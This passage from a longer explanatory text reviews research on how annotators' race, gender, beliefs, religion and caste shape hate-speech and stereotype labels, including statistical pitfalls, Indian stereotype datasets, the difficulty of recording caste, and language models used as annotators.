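In the story of the reply to the doctor, the invented annotators Meena, Rohit and Grace each gave the label that their background would suggest. Since 2016, several research groups have compared the labels of real annotators, most often Americans rating English comments. On average, groups such as men and women usually differ little, while people with different beliefs differ more. Group differences are clearer on particular kinds of text.

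### Annotators close to the subject

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from unscreened amateurs. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), the amateurs were more likely to wrongly label Twitter posts as racist or sexist. "Wrongly" here means by the activists' standard. The activists presumably also differed from the amateurs in politics and experiences, so the comparison can't show whether expertise caused the result.

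In a 2021 study of a fairly small dataset, Savannah Larimore and colleagues found that white and non-white annotators rated tweets differently, especially tweets about topics such as police brutality and anti-racist politics.

Goyal and colleagues then ran a much larger test of whether members of a targeted group label comments about that group differently. A contractor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings. The researchers chose the comments so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither.

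The table gives the odds that the control pool applied a label, divided by the odds that the other pool did. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control against African American pool | Control against LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
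| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Most of these differences are small. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments identity attacks, a ratio of 0.905 would mean the control pool called about 9.1% of them identity attacks. The ratios for threats are further from 1, but the pools' average threat ratings differed by a point or more on only about 0.5% of comments.

The pools disagreed more about individual comments than these averages suggest. For about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from another pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall averages. Some of them are due to chance, because each comment's average is based on only five ratings. But 71% of these disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the pools' averages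 matched.

The control pool rated more of the disputed comments as toxic than the targeted groups did. Of the comments disputed between the control and African American pools, the control pool rated 7.2% as toxic and the African American pool rated 4.5%. Members of a targeted group may therefore sometimes recognise that a remark about their group is harmless when outsiders don't.

Recruitment may have made the annotator pools more alike. Candidates had to answer screening questions about toxicity with at least 75% accuracy and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. The contractor then kept the highest scorers, so people whose idea of toxicity differed from the researchers' were less likely to be selected. But Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two targeted groups out of the screening, which would have limited this effect.

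### Beliefs about race, and race itself

Annotators' race may affect their labels mainly because people of different races tend to hold different beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) therefore measured both race and beliefs. They asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", were anti-Black but contained no swearing. Another five were in African-American English, and the last five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group.

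After rating the posts, the participants filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including support for unrestricted speech, the belief that hate speech harms its targets, and racist beliefs. The researchers measured racist beliefs with an established scale of resentment towards minorities and denial of racial inequality.

For the anti-Black posts, beliefs predicted the ratings much better than race or gender did. Participants with stronger racist beliefs rated the posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Conservatives also gave lower ratings (−0.37). Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants 3.59.

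Squaring a characteristic's correlation with the ratings gives the share of the variation between annotators associated with that characteristic. For offensiveness ratings, the share is about 26% for racist beliefs and 14% for political leaning. Converted to the same scale, Sap and colleagues' figures are 2 to 3% for gender and about 1% for race. The figure for race would be about 2% if half the participants, rather than 13%, had been Black. These shares overlap because some of the attitudes are correlated with race, gender or politics.

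The posts and the questionnaire also cover some of the same views. The scale measures denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts dismisses anti-Black racism as no big deal. Somebody who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it offensive. The correlation of −0.51 can still help a team choose annotators, but it isn't evidence that something separate causes their ratings.

Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African-American English. Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to find them more offensive.

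In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. This time the analysis accounted for some individuals rating everything more harshly than others. For anti-Black posts, only attitudes still had a detectable effect, not race, gender or political leaning. Conservatives rated posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist. Only about 35 of the annotators were Black, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of race.

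According to PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, a Harvard study of racism in tweets also found that individual characteristics explained part of the disagreement between people of different races, though they tended to agree that more aggressive tweets were more racist.

### Gender

The early results on gender differ. Sap and colleagues found in their first study that women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues, in which women gave Wikipedia comments lower toxicity ratings on average. Both results could be right, since discussions between Wikipedia editors have little in common with racist posts.

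Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked for gender differences in four datasets:

| Task | Male annotators | Female annotators | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the emotions in news headlines | 3 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Judging how similar or related two words are | 196 | 157 | 498 |
| Rating how positive or negative a text is | 736 | 744 | 14,071 |
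| Judging how far a writer is committed to a claim | 282 | 211 | 1,200 |

The only significant difference between men's and women's ratings across the four tasks was that men gave more middling answers, such as "somewhat positive", when rating how positive or negative a text was. Charts of the ratings seemed to show differences on all four tasks, so the researchers tested whether chance could explain them. They shuffled the annotators at random into two new groups of the same sizes, up to 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real men and women did. Women also did not agree with other women significantly more than they agreed with men.

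None of the four tasks involved hate speech, where Biester and colleagues think identity may matter more. The headline data also had only six annotators, too few for a proper test, because there are only 20 ways to choose three people out of six. The men gave ratings near zero more often, but one man who habitually answered zero could have produced this apparent difference between men and women.

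### Separating a group from its members

A multilevel model separates people's habits from the effect of their group. A simple version, for women's and men's ratings of offensive texts, is:

y(i, j) = m + b·G(i) + a(i) + t(j) + c·G(i)·X(j) + e(i, j)

Here y(i, j) is the rating that annotator i gives to text j. The other terms are:

- **m**, a baseline rating.
- **b·G(i)**, the term for the annotator's group. G(i) is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so b is the average gap between women and men. Statisticians call it a main effect.
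- **a(i)**, the term for the individual. It is positive for someone who rates more harshly than others in the same group.
- **t(j)**, the term for the text. It is positive for a text that annotators in general rate as more offensive.
- **c·G(i)·X(j)**, the interaction of group with text. If X(j) is +½ for texts with a sexual slur and −½ for the rest, c is the difference between the gender gap on texts with a slur and the gap on other texts.
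- **e(i, j)**, whatever is left over.

A main effect of zero doesn't mean that a group makes no difference. Suppose that half the texts contain a sexual slur, and that women and men give these average ratings:

| | Texts with a sexual slur | Other texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Men | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The main effect b is zero here, but the interaction c is 1. A team that looked only at the last column might hire ten men and get a dataset that understates how offensive the slurs are to women.

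The individual term matters because ratings by the same person aren't independent. Suppose ten women and ten men each rate the same 100 texts, and gender has no effect, but some people are stricter than others. Their personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, and each person's ratings vary around that person's average with a standard deviation of 1. The women's average will then typically differ from the men's by about a quarter of a point, because one group happened to get more of the strict raters.

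A model without a(i) treats the 2,000 ratings as if 2,000 different people had given them. On that assumption, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.05, so a gap of a quarter of a point looks highly significant. Even though no gender difference exists, researchers who used this model would report a significant one about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Collecting more ratings from the same people wouldn't help, because there would still be only ten women.

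Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found the same problem in real data. They reran Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens's 2023 analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 annotators rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The original model had a term for each text but not for each annotator. The table shows some of the estimates before and after Maurer and colleagues added the annotator terms, with standard errors in brackets. Each estimate is the gap, in rating points, between a group and its reference group.

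| Annotators | Without the individual term | With the individual term |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 (0.04), p < 0.001 | 0.19 (0.16), p = 0.24 |
| Aged 25 to 29 | −0.30 (0.04), p < 0.001 | −0.30 (0.16), p = 0.06 |
| Women | −0.02 (0.02), p = 0.30 | −0.01 (0.07), p = 0.84 |

The estimates barely moved, but the standard errors grew about three and a half times, and none of the group differences remained statistically significant. Leaving out the individual term had exaggerated the evidence for those differences. The corrected model doesn't prove that the groups are alike, because its 95% interval for Black annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which is consistent with no gap or a gap of half a point.

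Larimore and colleagues' model also had no term for individual raters. Goyal and colleagues included each rater's ID only as an ordinary covariate, which doesn't give each person a separate baseline. Both analyses therefore probably overstate how certain their group differences are.

### What remains in four datasets

Maurer and colleagues then fitted larger multilevel models to four English datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful comments. One of these datasets, *D3CODE* (2024), has ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. *D3CODE* argues that people disagree about what is offensive partly because they hold different moral values, so it also records the annotators' moral values. The counts below are for the cleaned data.

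| Dataset | Annotators | Texts | Some of the facts recorded about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | 1,500 | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, occupation |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | 3,556 | Gender, race, religion, education, ideology |
| *D3CODE* | 4,309 | 4,402 | Gender, age, country, moral values, perceived social status |
| Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data | 10,958 | 97,489 | Gender, ethnicity, politics, importance of religion, experience of online abuse |

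The researchers modelled hundreds of possible effects at once, including annotator characteristics, text features, and interactions. To limit false positives, they used a statistical method that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero. This standard is strict, so an effect that didn't meet it may still exist.

In POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, no main effect of annotators' demographics or attitudes survived. Of the 22 effects that did, 16 were effects of text features, such as the number of hateful or negative words. The other six were interactions. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.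 Analysing age alone would not have revealed either pattern.

*D3CODE* split its annotators at random into two halves and fitted a model to each. The only main effect found in both halves was that of a moral value called care, the importance a person attaches to protecting vulnerable people from harm. Some of the interactions were between identity and particular words. One suggests that women give higher ratings than men to texts with slurs related to prostitution, perhaps because these slurs target women.

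Annotators differ in how strongly they react to slurs, as well as in how strict they are overall. The models gave each annotator a separate baseline but not a separate reaction to slurs, because Maurer and colleagues found that the extra terms required too much computation. A few women who react very strongly could therefore make the gender interaction look more certain than it is. This risk is smaller in *D3CODE* than it would be in POPQUORN, since no small group of people dominates the ratings. But only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves of the annotators, even though both halves rated the same texts under the same instructions. A team that hired a second, similar set of annotators could expect some of its group differences to change.

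Kumar and colleagues' dataset was too large to analyse whole, so Maurer and colleagues analysed three subsets, together about 16% of the data. Two main effects remained in all three: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether the annotator thought it should be removed. Both are attitudes to the comment itself, and measuring them is close to collecting the toxicity rating a second time, so they explain little about why people disagree.

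### An apparent effect of religion

In one surviving interaction in Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu annotators' ratings appeared to be lower relative to others' the more slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters a text contained. This could be read to mean that Hindus are more tolerant of slang, or that they understood foreign words that other annotators mistook for abuse.

Maurer and colleagues read the texts and found that the pattern came from which annotators received which texts. By coincidence, texts with many such words had gone to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. Each text in this dataset has only about four annotators, which leaves few chances to compare Hindu and other annotators on the same text.

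The same problem could easily arise in a dataset on caste. If a project's Dalit annotators mostly live in Maharashtra, they may receive most of the Marathi posts. Any peculiarity of those posts could then look like a trait of Dalit annotators. A project can avoid this by giving every annotator some of the same texts, or by assigning texts at random within each language.

### Groups and polarised ratings

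Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, seem to contradict these results. They conclude that gender and race consistently explain polarised ratings, meaning ratings that split into separate groups.

Their starting point is a measure called nDFU, short for normalised distance from unimodality. Draw a bar chart of the ratings that one comment received, find the tallest bar, and move away from it in each direction. If the bars only get shorter, the ratings form a single camp and nDFU is 0. If they rise again, there is a second camp:

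nDFU = largest rise from one bar to the next ÷ height of the tallest bar

Suppose that ten Dalit annotators and ten from dominant castes rate the reply to the doctor from 1 (harmless) to 5 (hateful):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit annotators | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Dominant-caste annotators | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

When all the annotators are counted together, the tallest bar is at 5, with six ratings. Moving left from there, the bars fall to two ratings and then rise to four. That is a rise of two, so nDFU is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Within each caste group, the bars never rise as you move away from the tallest one, so nDFU is 0, which means that caste accounts for the split in this invented case.

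Any small group might look united by luck. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore compare each real group with random groups of the same size. They average the results over all the comments that show some polarisation, and call the resulting score apunim:

apunim = (P_group − P_random) ÷ (1 − P_random)

P_group is the average nDFU within the real group, and P_random is the average within the random groups. If the random groups averaged 0.30 and the Dalit annotators averaged 0, the score would be −0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about −0.43.

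By this formula, a group that is more united than random groups gets a negative score. The paper's explanation reverses the signs, giving a positive score to a group that disagrees with everyone else and a negative score to a group that is divided internally. A score far from zero therefore suggests that a group stands out, but the sign doesn't reliably show how.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied the measure to Sap and colleagues' data, a sample of Kumar and colleagues' data, and two sets of chatbot conversations called DICES. At least one racial group had a significant score in three of the four datasets. Gender had significant scores in only two, which is hard to call consistent. The paper's text lists Kumar and colleagues' data as a third, but the full results show no significant score for men or women there. The scores also varied in size, with women scoring −0.24 in Sap and colleagues'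 data but only −0.02 in the larger DICES set. Transgender annotators had the highest score, 0.53, but it is based on just 31 ratings.

In the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarised however the researchers divided the annotators, so no group, known or unknown, could fully explain the disagreement. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their estimates became more reliable with more annotators per comment, but improved little beyond about 20.

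### How both results can hold

A main effect and a polarisation score measure different things. In the earlier table of women's and men's ratings, the gender gap was half a point on texts with a sexual slur and half a point in the opposite direction on the rest, so it averaged to zero over all texts. Yet gender would still help to explain the split on each comment, which is where Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos look for its effect. They warn against merging the ratings of different comments because opposite splits can cancel out. In a multilevel model, the same pattern appears as an interaction, the type of effect Maurer and colleagues found.

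Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also include only comments with polarised ratings, whereas the multilevel models include the many texts on which nearly everyone agrees. Identity could therefore have a large effect on the labels for disputed comments but hardly any effect across a whole dataset.

Part of the disagreement may also come from how each method treats individual annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos' formula draws new random groups for each comment, whereas a real group contains many of the same people throughout, particularly in DICES, where dozens of annotators rated each conversation. If three members of a group have unusual habits, those habits recur across the data and can look like a trait of the group. Biester and colleagues avoided this by keeping each annotator's labels together when they moved annotators between groups. Repeating the polarisation test in that way would show how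 much of the effect of race and gender remains. For now, the evidence that identity matters for particular texts is stronger than the evidence for any one group's effect.

### Religion and caste

The evidence on religion is thin. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos' scores for Kumar and colleagues' data rose steadily with the importance annotators gave to religion, from −0.11 for those who called it unimportant to 0.06 for those who called it very important. Only the first score was significant. Maurer and colleagues found in the same data that the importance of religion to annotators changed how closely their toxicity ratings followed their views on removing a comment. Both results concern the importance of religion to annotators, not which religion they belong to, so we can't infer from them whether Hindu and Muslim annotators would label the same anti-Muslim post differently.

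No published study appears to have compared annotators of different castes, although Sap and colleagues suggested in 2021 that somebody should study how perceptions of toxicity vary by caste in India. None of the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed records caste. Many datasets record nothing about their annotators. When Biester and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 23 dataset papers, 16 replied, and most of those said they had not collected demographic information or thought of doing so.

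Existing labels can also make it hard to identify which texts are about caste. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a multilingual collection of social media comments, uses a single label for caste and class prejudice because many comments were derogatory but vague. In Bangla comments about the singer Ranu Mondol, for example, it was often unclear whether the target was her caste or her poverty. A researcher who wanted to test whether Dalit annotators react differently to caste insults would first have to separate them from class insults.

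The American studies suggest how to design a comparison by caste. It would need many annotators from each group, because a few people's habits can look like a group difference. If ratings vary as much as assumed in the earlier example of ten women and ten men, a study would need more than 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of a quarter of a point. Testing whether the gap between groups depends on the type of remark could take fewer people. If every annotator rates both open slurs and veiled remarks like the reply to the doctor, each person's general strictness cancels out of the comparison between the two.

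The study should also record annotators' beliefs, such as whether they support reservations. If researchers recorded only caste, they couldn't tell whether a difference in labels came from annotators' experience of caste or from their politics. They would also have to keep employers from learning annotators' castes, or people like Meena might refuse to take part.

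## Who labelled the datasets on caste, religion and gender?

Hardly any datasets record annotators' castes, which researchers need to know to compare Dalit annotators with dominant-caste ones. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about annotators' backgrounds. Among the rest, 33 give age and 33 give gender, but only three give political leanings. The survey's list of reported attributes includes neither caste nor religion. *HatePRISM* (2025) has a checklist for reviewing such datasets, and its nine questions about annotators cover religion and race but not caste.

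Many of the datasets that cover caste are stereotype benchmarks, which test whether a model prefers stereotyped statements about a group. Their annotators judge whether a belief is common in India rather than whether a remark offends them. They can only do this if they have come across the belief, so an annotator's background may matter more than it did in the American studies of offensive comments.

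### Six annotators and 1,296 pairs

Bhatt and colleagues built one of the first Indian datasets of this kind in 2022. Each item pairs a group with a word, such as "Bihari" with "labourer". The researchers combined the names of regional groups and six religions with lists of professions, school subjects, verbs, and adjectives for things like behaviour and wealth. This produced far too many pairs, so they kept only those that appeared together in at least one of 54 million English sentences from Indian news and magazines. They also dropped words that occurred with every group. That left 1,296 pairs about religion and 2,556 about region. The researchers acknowledge that this method excluded stereotypes that people voice but newspapers don't print.

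They then recruited three men and three women as annotators, choosing them for variety in gender and region. Two came from the North-East, two from central India, one from the west and one from the south. The paper doesn't give their religions or castes, so a reader can't tell whether any Muslim judged the pairs about Muslims. The annotators attended online training and did a trial round in which they had to justify every answer. They earned a dollar for every three pairs.

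For each pair, the annotators answered the question "Do you think this is a Stereotype widely held by the society?" They could answer yes, no or unsure. They could therefore answer yes for a stereotype they rejected themselves.

| Annotators who called the pair a stereotype | Religion pairs | Region pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 692 (53%) | 2,083 (81%) |
| At least one | 604 (47%) | 473 (19%) |
| At least two | 229 (18%) | 86 (3%) |
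| At least three | 52 (4%) | 15 (0.6%) |

Depending on how many votes a user demands, the dataset holds 604 religious stereotypes or only 52.

The votes also depended on who saw a pair first. Three annotators judged each pair, and it went to a second round only if at least two of them called it a stereotype. The researchers wanted to be confident in the stereotypes they kept, and this rule saved money on the rest. But if only the two annotators from the North-East knew a certain stereotype, and the first three annotators were picked at random, the chance that both would be among them is one in five. Otherwise the pair would get at most one vote, and the remaining annotators would never see it. A stereotype known to all three women and none of the men would reach the second round half the time.

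Judging by the table, such splits were common. Some pairs received six votes, so the second round evidently went to the other three annotators. Of the 229 religion pairs that reached that round, 177 finished with exactly two votes, which means two of the first three annotators saw a stereotype and none of the other three did. Bhatt and colleagues released every annotator's answers, so others can study these disagreements, though not by the annotators' religion or caste.

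The pairs with the most votes don't describe the most harmful beliefs. All six annotators accepted the pair "Hindu" and "pandit", which is close to a definition because a pandit is a Hindu priest or scholar. Only three accepted "Muslim" and "terrorist".

The team also tried to collect stereotypes about caste and gender identity, but the results were unreliable. They suggest that their six annotators may have known too little about the marginalised groups and what those groups experience, and they describe the difficulty of finding annotators with that knowledge as a major obstacle to covering more kinds of bias. Their explanation is plausible but untested. The answers might also have been unreliable because caste stereotypes vary from place to place, or because some annotators felt awkward discussing them.

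### Surveys, professors and small teams

A survey published the next year had more success with caste. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) describes SPICE, a collection of stereotypes that respondents wrote in answer to open questions. They could name any group and any trait instead of judging a prepared list. SPICE contains at least 476 stereotypes about gender, 165 about religion and 121 about caste.

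The survey also recorded respondents' own religion and caste category, and many respondents described stereotypes about their own group. Scheduled Caste respondents reported that people think of Dalits as uneducated and untouchable, and of Scheduled Caste people as poor and as getting reservations. The belief about reservations is behind the "quota doctor" remark. Some answers were very local. For example, only respondents in the suburban south linked the Mangala, a southern caste, with barbers, so a panel with one southern member could easily have missed this stereotype.

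*IndiCASA* (Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues, 2025) criticises SPICE for relying heavily on students at urban universities and missing rural people and those who don't speak English. Recording caste doesn't solve this problem, because a Dalit student at a city university and a Dalit farm labourer may hear different insults.

Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2024), based at Oxford, wrote the sentences in *INDIAN-BHED* themselves instead of using annotators in the usual sense. They drew on academic literature, hate-speech datasets and the lead author's own knowledge to write 112 sentences about caste and 120 about religion. Three professors in India, one working on linguistics, one on caste and one on Islam, then reviewed the sentences. On their advice, the team removed 11 caste sentences and added five, and added three about religion, which left 106 about caste and 123 about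 religion.

The professors' advice changed what the test can detect. They proposed adding sentences about crime among Dalits and about Muslim men tricking Hindu women into marriage. They also had the team remove sentences describing Dalits as hard-working and Muslims as artistic, which they considered debatable as stereotypes. In the final set, half of the caste sentences are positive stereotypes of Brahmins and 40% are negative stereotypes of Dalits. The test can therefore look for hostile associations, but it would probably miss patronising ones, such as the idea that Dalits are natural labourers. The paper's data statement gives the professors' fields but not their castes or religions, so it doesn't show whether a professor of caste studies, who knows the research on caste prejudice, has also experienced it.

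For *IndiBias*, Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's ChatGPT and InstructGPT to generate ten positive and ten negative attributes for each group. Three annotators then judged whether each attribute was a common stereotype, and the team kept those that at least two accepted. One annotator was Muslim and two were Hindu, but the paper doesn't give their castes.

The two Hindus among those three could add a stereotype about Muslims to the dataset even if the Muslim annotator had never encountered it, and could keep out one that only the Muslim annotator recognised. No Christian, Sikh, Buddhist or Jain voted on the stereotypes about those religions. All five of the project's annotators, three men and two women aged 20 to 35, had studied computing. Two were doctoral students in computer science and the others had degrees in computer applications. During several days of training,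 an expert told them which of their annotations were wrong, and this would have made their answers more alike.

*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduced INDIC-BIAS, a benchmark covering 85 groups, including 24 castes, 19 tribes and 12 religions. Its team was larger than the earlier dataset's, and its 22 annotators (20 according to the paper's introduction) proposed the stereotypes themselves, listing ones they knew from their own lives. Five sociologists then removed neutral statements, such as that Sikhs wear turbans. A similar review would probably have removed the pairing of "Hindu" with "pandit" from the earlier dataset.

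The paper describes the annotators as varied in region, language and community, but its main text doesn't break them down by caste, religion or gender. The 22 annotators could have belonged to at most 22 of the 43 castes and tribes, so the stereotypes about the other groups, about half of the total, must have come from outsiders. Outsiders often hold the stereotypes themselves, so they can report them accurately, but they may not know which ones hurt the people described.

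### Datasets built on other datasets

A small team's decisions can affect datasets that it never worked on. Santhosh G S and colleagues took sentences from IndiBias, whose caste and religion stereotypes had come from a chatbot and three voters. They had three language models write variations on the originals and ended up with 2,575 sentences, 498 of them about caste. Language experts corrected the sentences, and social scientists removed those that expressed neither a clear stereotype nor its opposite. The main text doesn't say how many experts there were or who they were.

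*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with hints about a person's group instead of naming the group. For example, "wears Janeu", a reference to the sacred thread, hints that someone is a Brahmin. The question templates about caste came from *BharatBBQ* (2025), a benchmark in several Indian languages. Two annotators rated samples of each *BharatBBQ* translation for fluency and accuracy. Those ratings show that the Tamil reads well, but they don't show whether Tamil speakers hold the stereotype.

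To check the hints, Vedula and colleagues recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. A hundred people from around the world judged 124 sentences about traits such as gender and religion, and ten people based in India judged the 16 sentences about caste. Each person earned a dollar for a batch of 16 or 20 sentences. Per item, that is about a sixth of what the annotators of the 1,296 religion pairs earned. The researchers recorded only nationality, which participants could leave out, so they don't know the caste of the ten people who judged the caste sentences.

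They kept a hint if annotators agreed well beyond chance on the group it suggested, leaving out anyone who answered "don't know". This makes sense for learning what a hint means to people who recognise it. But if six of the ten annotators had never heard of a custom and the other four all linked it to Dalits, the agreement would count as perfect. Because so few people judged the caste hints, one dataset could rely on the answers of just three or four people.

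The table compares these datasets with two more from 2026 and an earlier one by activists, which the next part discusses.

| Dataset | Who supplied, labelled or checked it | How the makers chose them | Background reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues' pairs, 2022 | 6 annotators | For variety in gender and region | Gender and region, but not caste or religion |
| SPICE, 2023 | Students | Open survey at universities | Caste category, religion and region |
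| *The Uli Dataset*, 2023 | 16 annotators | Mostly activists and researchers on gender and sexuality | Some identified as Dalit, Muslim or trans |
| Sahoo and colleagues' IndiBias, 2024 | 5 annotators, 3 of whom judged the attributes | Training in computing and knowledge of India | Gender, and religion for the 3, but not caste |
| Khandelwal and colleagues' Indian-BhED, 2024 | The authors and 3 professors | For their academic fields | Academic field only |
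| Nawale and colleagues' INDIC-BIAS, 2025 | 22 annotators and 5 sociologists | For variety in region, language and community | No breakdown in the main text |
| Santhosh G S and colleagues' IndiCASA, 2025 | Language experts and social scientists | For their expertise | None in the main text |
| Vedula and colleagues' caste hints, 2026 | 10 annotators | Prolific users based in India | Nationality, if they gave it |
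| *IndoBias*, 2026 | Indonesian speakers | For knowledge of local norms | Region of upbringing |
| *GENDIS*, 2026 | 9 annotators, 3 each from India, Kenya and Nigeria | Nationals of the country concerned | Gender, by national team |

### Why caste is hard to record

A form can ask for an annotator's gender with a few boxes and a space for other answers. A short list can't cover the more than 3,000 *jatis*, so a team that asks about caste has to choose between detail and broad categories.

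The broad caste categories are inconsistent. The five caste terms in IndiBias are Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, OBC (Other Backward Classes) and SC/ST. The first three are *varnas*, the others are legal categories, and the last combines Dalits with Adivasis. Khandelwal and colleagues use "Dalit" for all the lower castes, and state that over 60% of Indians are Dalits. This is far above the earlier estimates of 17% and 25% because it includes many OBC people. If two projects used these definitions on their annotator forms, the same person could be OBC in one dataset and Dalit in the other.

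Legal categories aren't uniform either, because India lists Scheduled Castes state by state. The Dhobi, a caste of washermen, are a Scheduled Caste in Uttar Pradesh but an Other Backward Class in Maharashtra. The law also limits Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A Christian from a Dalit family would have to choose a different category, although her neighbours may treat her as a Dalit.

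The Indian government has had the same problem on a much larger scale. Its 2011 Socio-Economic and Caste Census let people state their caste in their own words. The government later told the Supreme Court that this had produced more than 4.6 million different names, compared with 4,147 castes in the 1931 census. Many people had given a clan, a surname or a sub-caste, and spellings varied. In 2025 the government decided to count every caste in the next census, planned for 2027. An open question lets people use their own name for their community, but officials then have to decide which answers mean the same thing. Answers chosen from a fixed list are easier to count, but the list leaves out any community that its compilers forget.

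A dataset team has far fewer answers to sort, but with so few annotators, publishing their backgrounds can make them identifiable. If a paper reports that one of its three annotators is a Dalit woman from Nagpur, her colleagues will know who she is. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, had three annotators in each country and described them only as national teams so that readers couldn't identify individuals. One of the nine annotators didn't fill in the background form, and the researchers supplied that person's details from their own knowledge. Doing this with caste could reveal something the annotator had chosen to hide.

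*IndoBias* (2026), a stereotype benchmark for Indonesian languages, asks annotators only where they grew up and uses the answers only to describe the group as a whole. Making questions optional also protects annotators, but it leaves gaps in the data. Most of the 16 annotators for *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of hateful videos in Mexican Spanish, didn't say whether they were LGBTQ+. A few identified themselves as LGBTQ+, but readers can't tell how many of the others were.

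Publishing annotators' names gives them credit, but it can also reveal their caste to readers who know the surnames, so annotators can reasonably disagree about whether to be named. *The Uli Dataset* (2023), whose annotators included people who openly identified as Dalit, names every annotator as a co-author except one who asked for anonymity.

### Guessing caste from surnames

A team with names but no caste data cannot reliably infer caste from the names. Some surnames point to one community, but others, such as Kumar and Singh, occur in many castes, and some families have changed or dropped a surname to escape prejudice. First names are no more reliable as a guide to religion. Vedula and colleagues note that "Sameer" suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

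Even an accurate program would often be wrong when it labels someone as a member of a minority. If 170 of 1,000 annotators were Dalits, a program that classifies 90% of each group correctly would find 153 of them but also label 83 others as Dalits, so 35% of its Dalit labels would be wrong. If only 5% of the annotators were Dalits, 68% of those labels would be wrong.

Such errors would also make real differences look smaller. Suppose the Dalits among the first 1,000 rate caste insults half a point higher than everyone else. Because each of the program's two groups contains some people who belong in the other, comparing the groups would show a gap of only about 0.3 points, and a researcher might conclude that caste matters less than it does.

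More accurate guesses would put annotators in more danger, because a file of correct guesses would expose those who had kept their caste from an employer or a landlord, without giving them a chance to refuse. Asking annotators directly, and letting them decline, gives less complete data but puts them at much less risk.

### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of this work, so the annotator's caste is no longer in question, but the bias remains. In IndiBias, models generated the stereotypes and people could only accept or reject them. If ChatGPT never generated the stereotype that people call Dalit doctors "quota doctors", annotators could not add it. The dataset would then test other models only on stereotypes that ChatGPT had generated.

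Nawale and colleagues largely avoided this by starting with stereotypes from people. They used GPT-4o to turn these into thousands of scenarios, which annotators checked. They then used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge long answers from 14 models, either by choosing the better of two answers or by checking whether an answer had linked a group with its stereotype.

The researchers compared this judge with human annotators on 250 answers for each of the two tasks, and reported agreement above 90%. That supports using it to grade more answers than people could, but the figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. Agreement could also be poor for one caste or religion even when the overall figure is high. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, was also one of the 14 models tested, so it graded its own answers as well as the other models'.

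In 2024, Virginia Felkner and colleagues found that models often struggled to label bias and tended to reinforce the majority's view when the text concerned a marginalised group. Santhosh G S and colleagues cite this work, and for this reason they had people check the generated sentences in IndiCASA. Vedula and colleagues gave their test fixed answers so that it needed no model as a judge.

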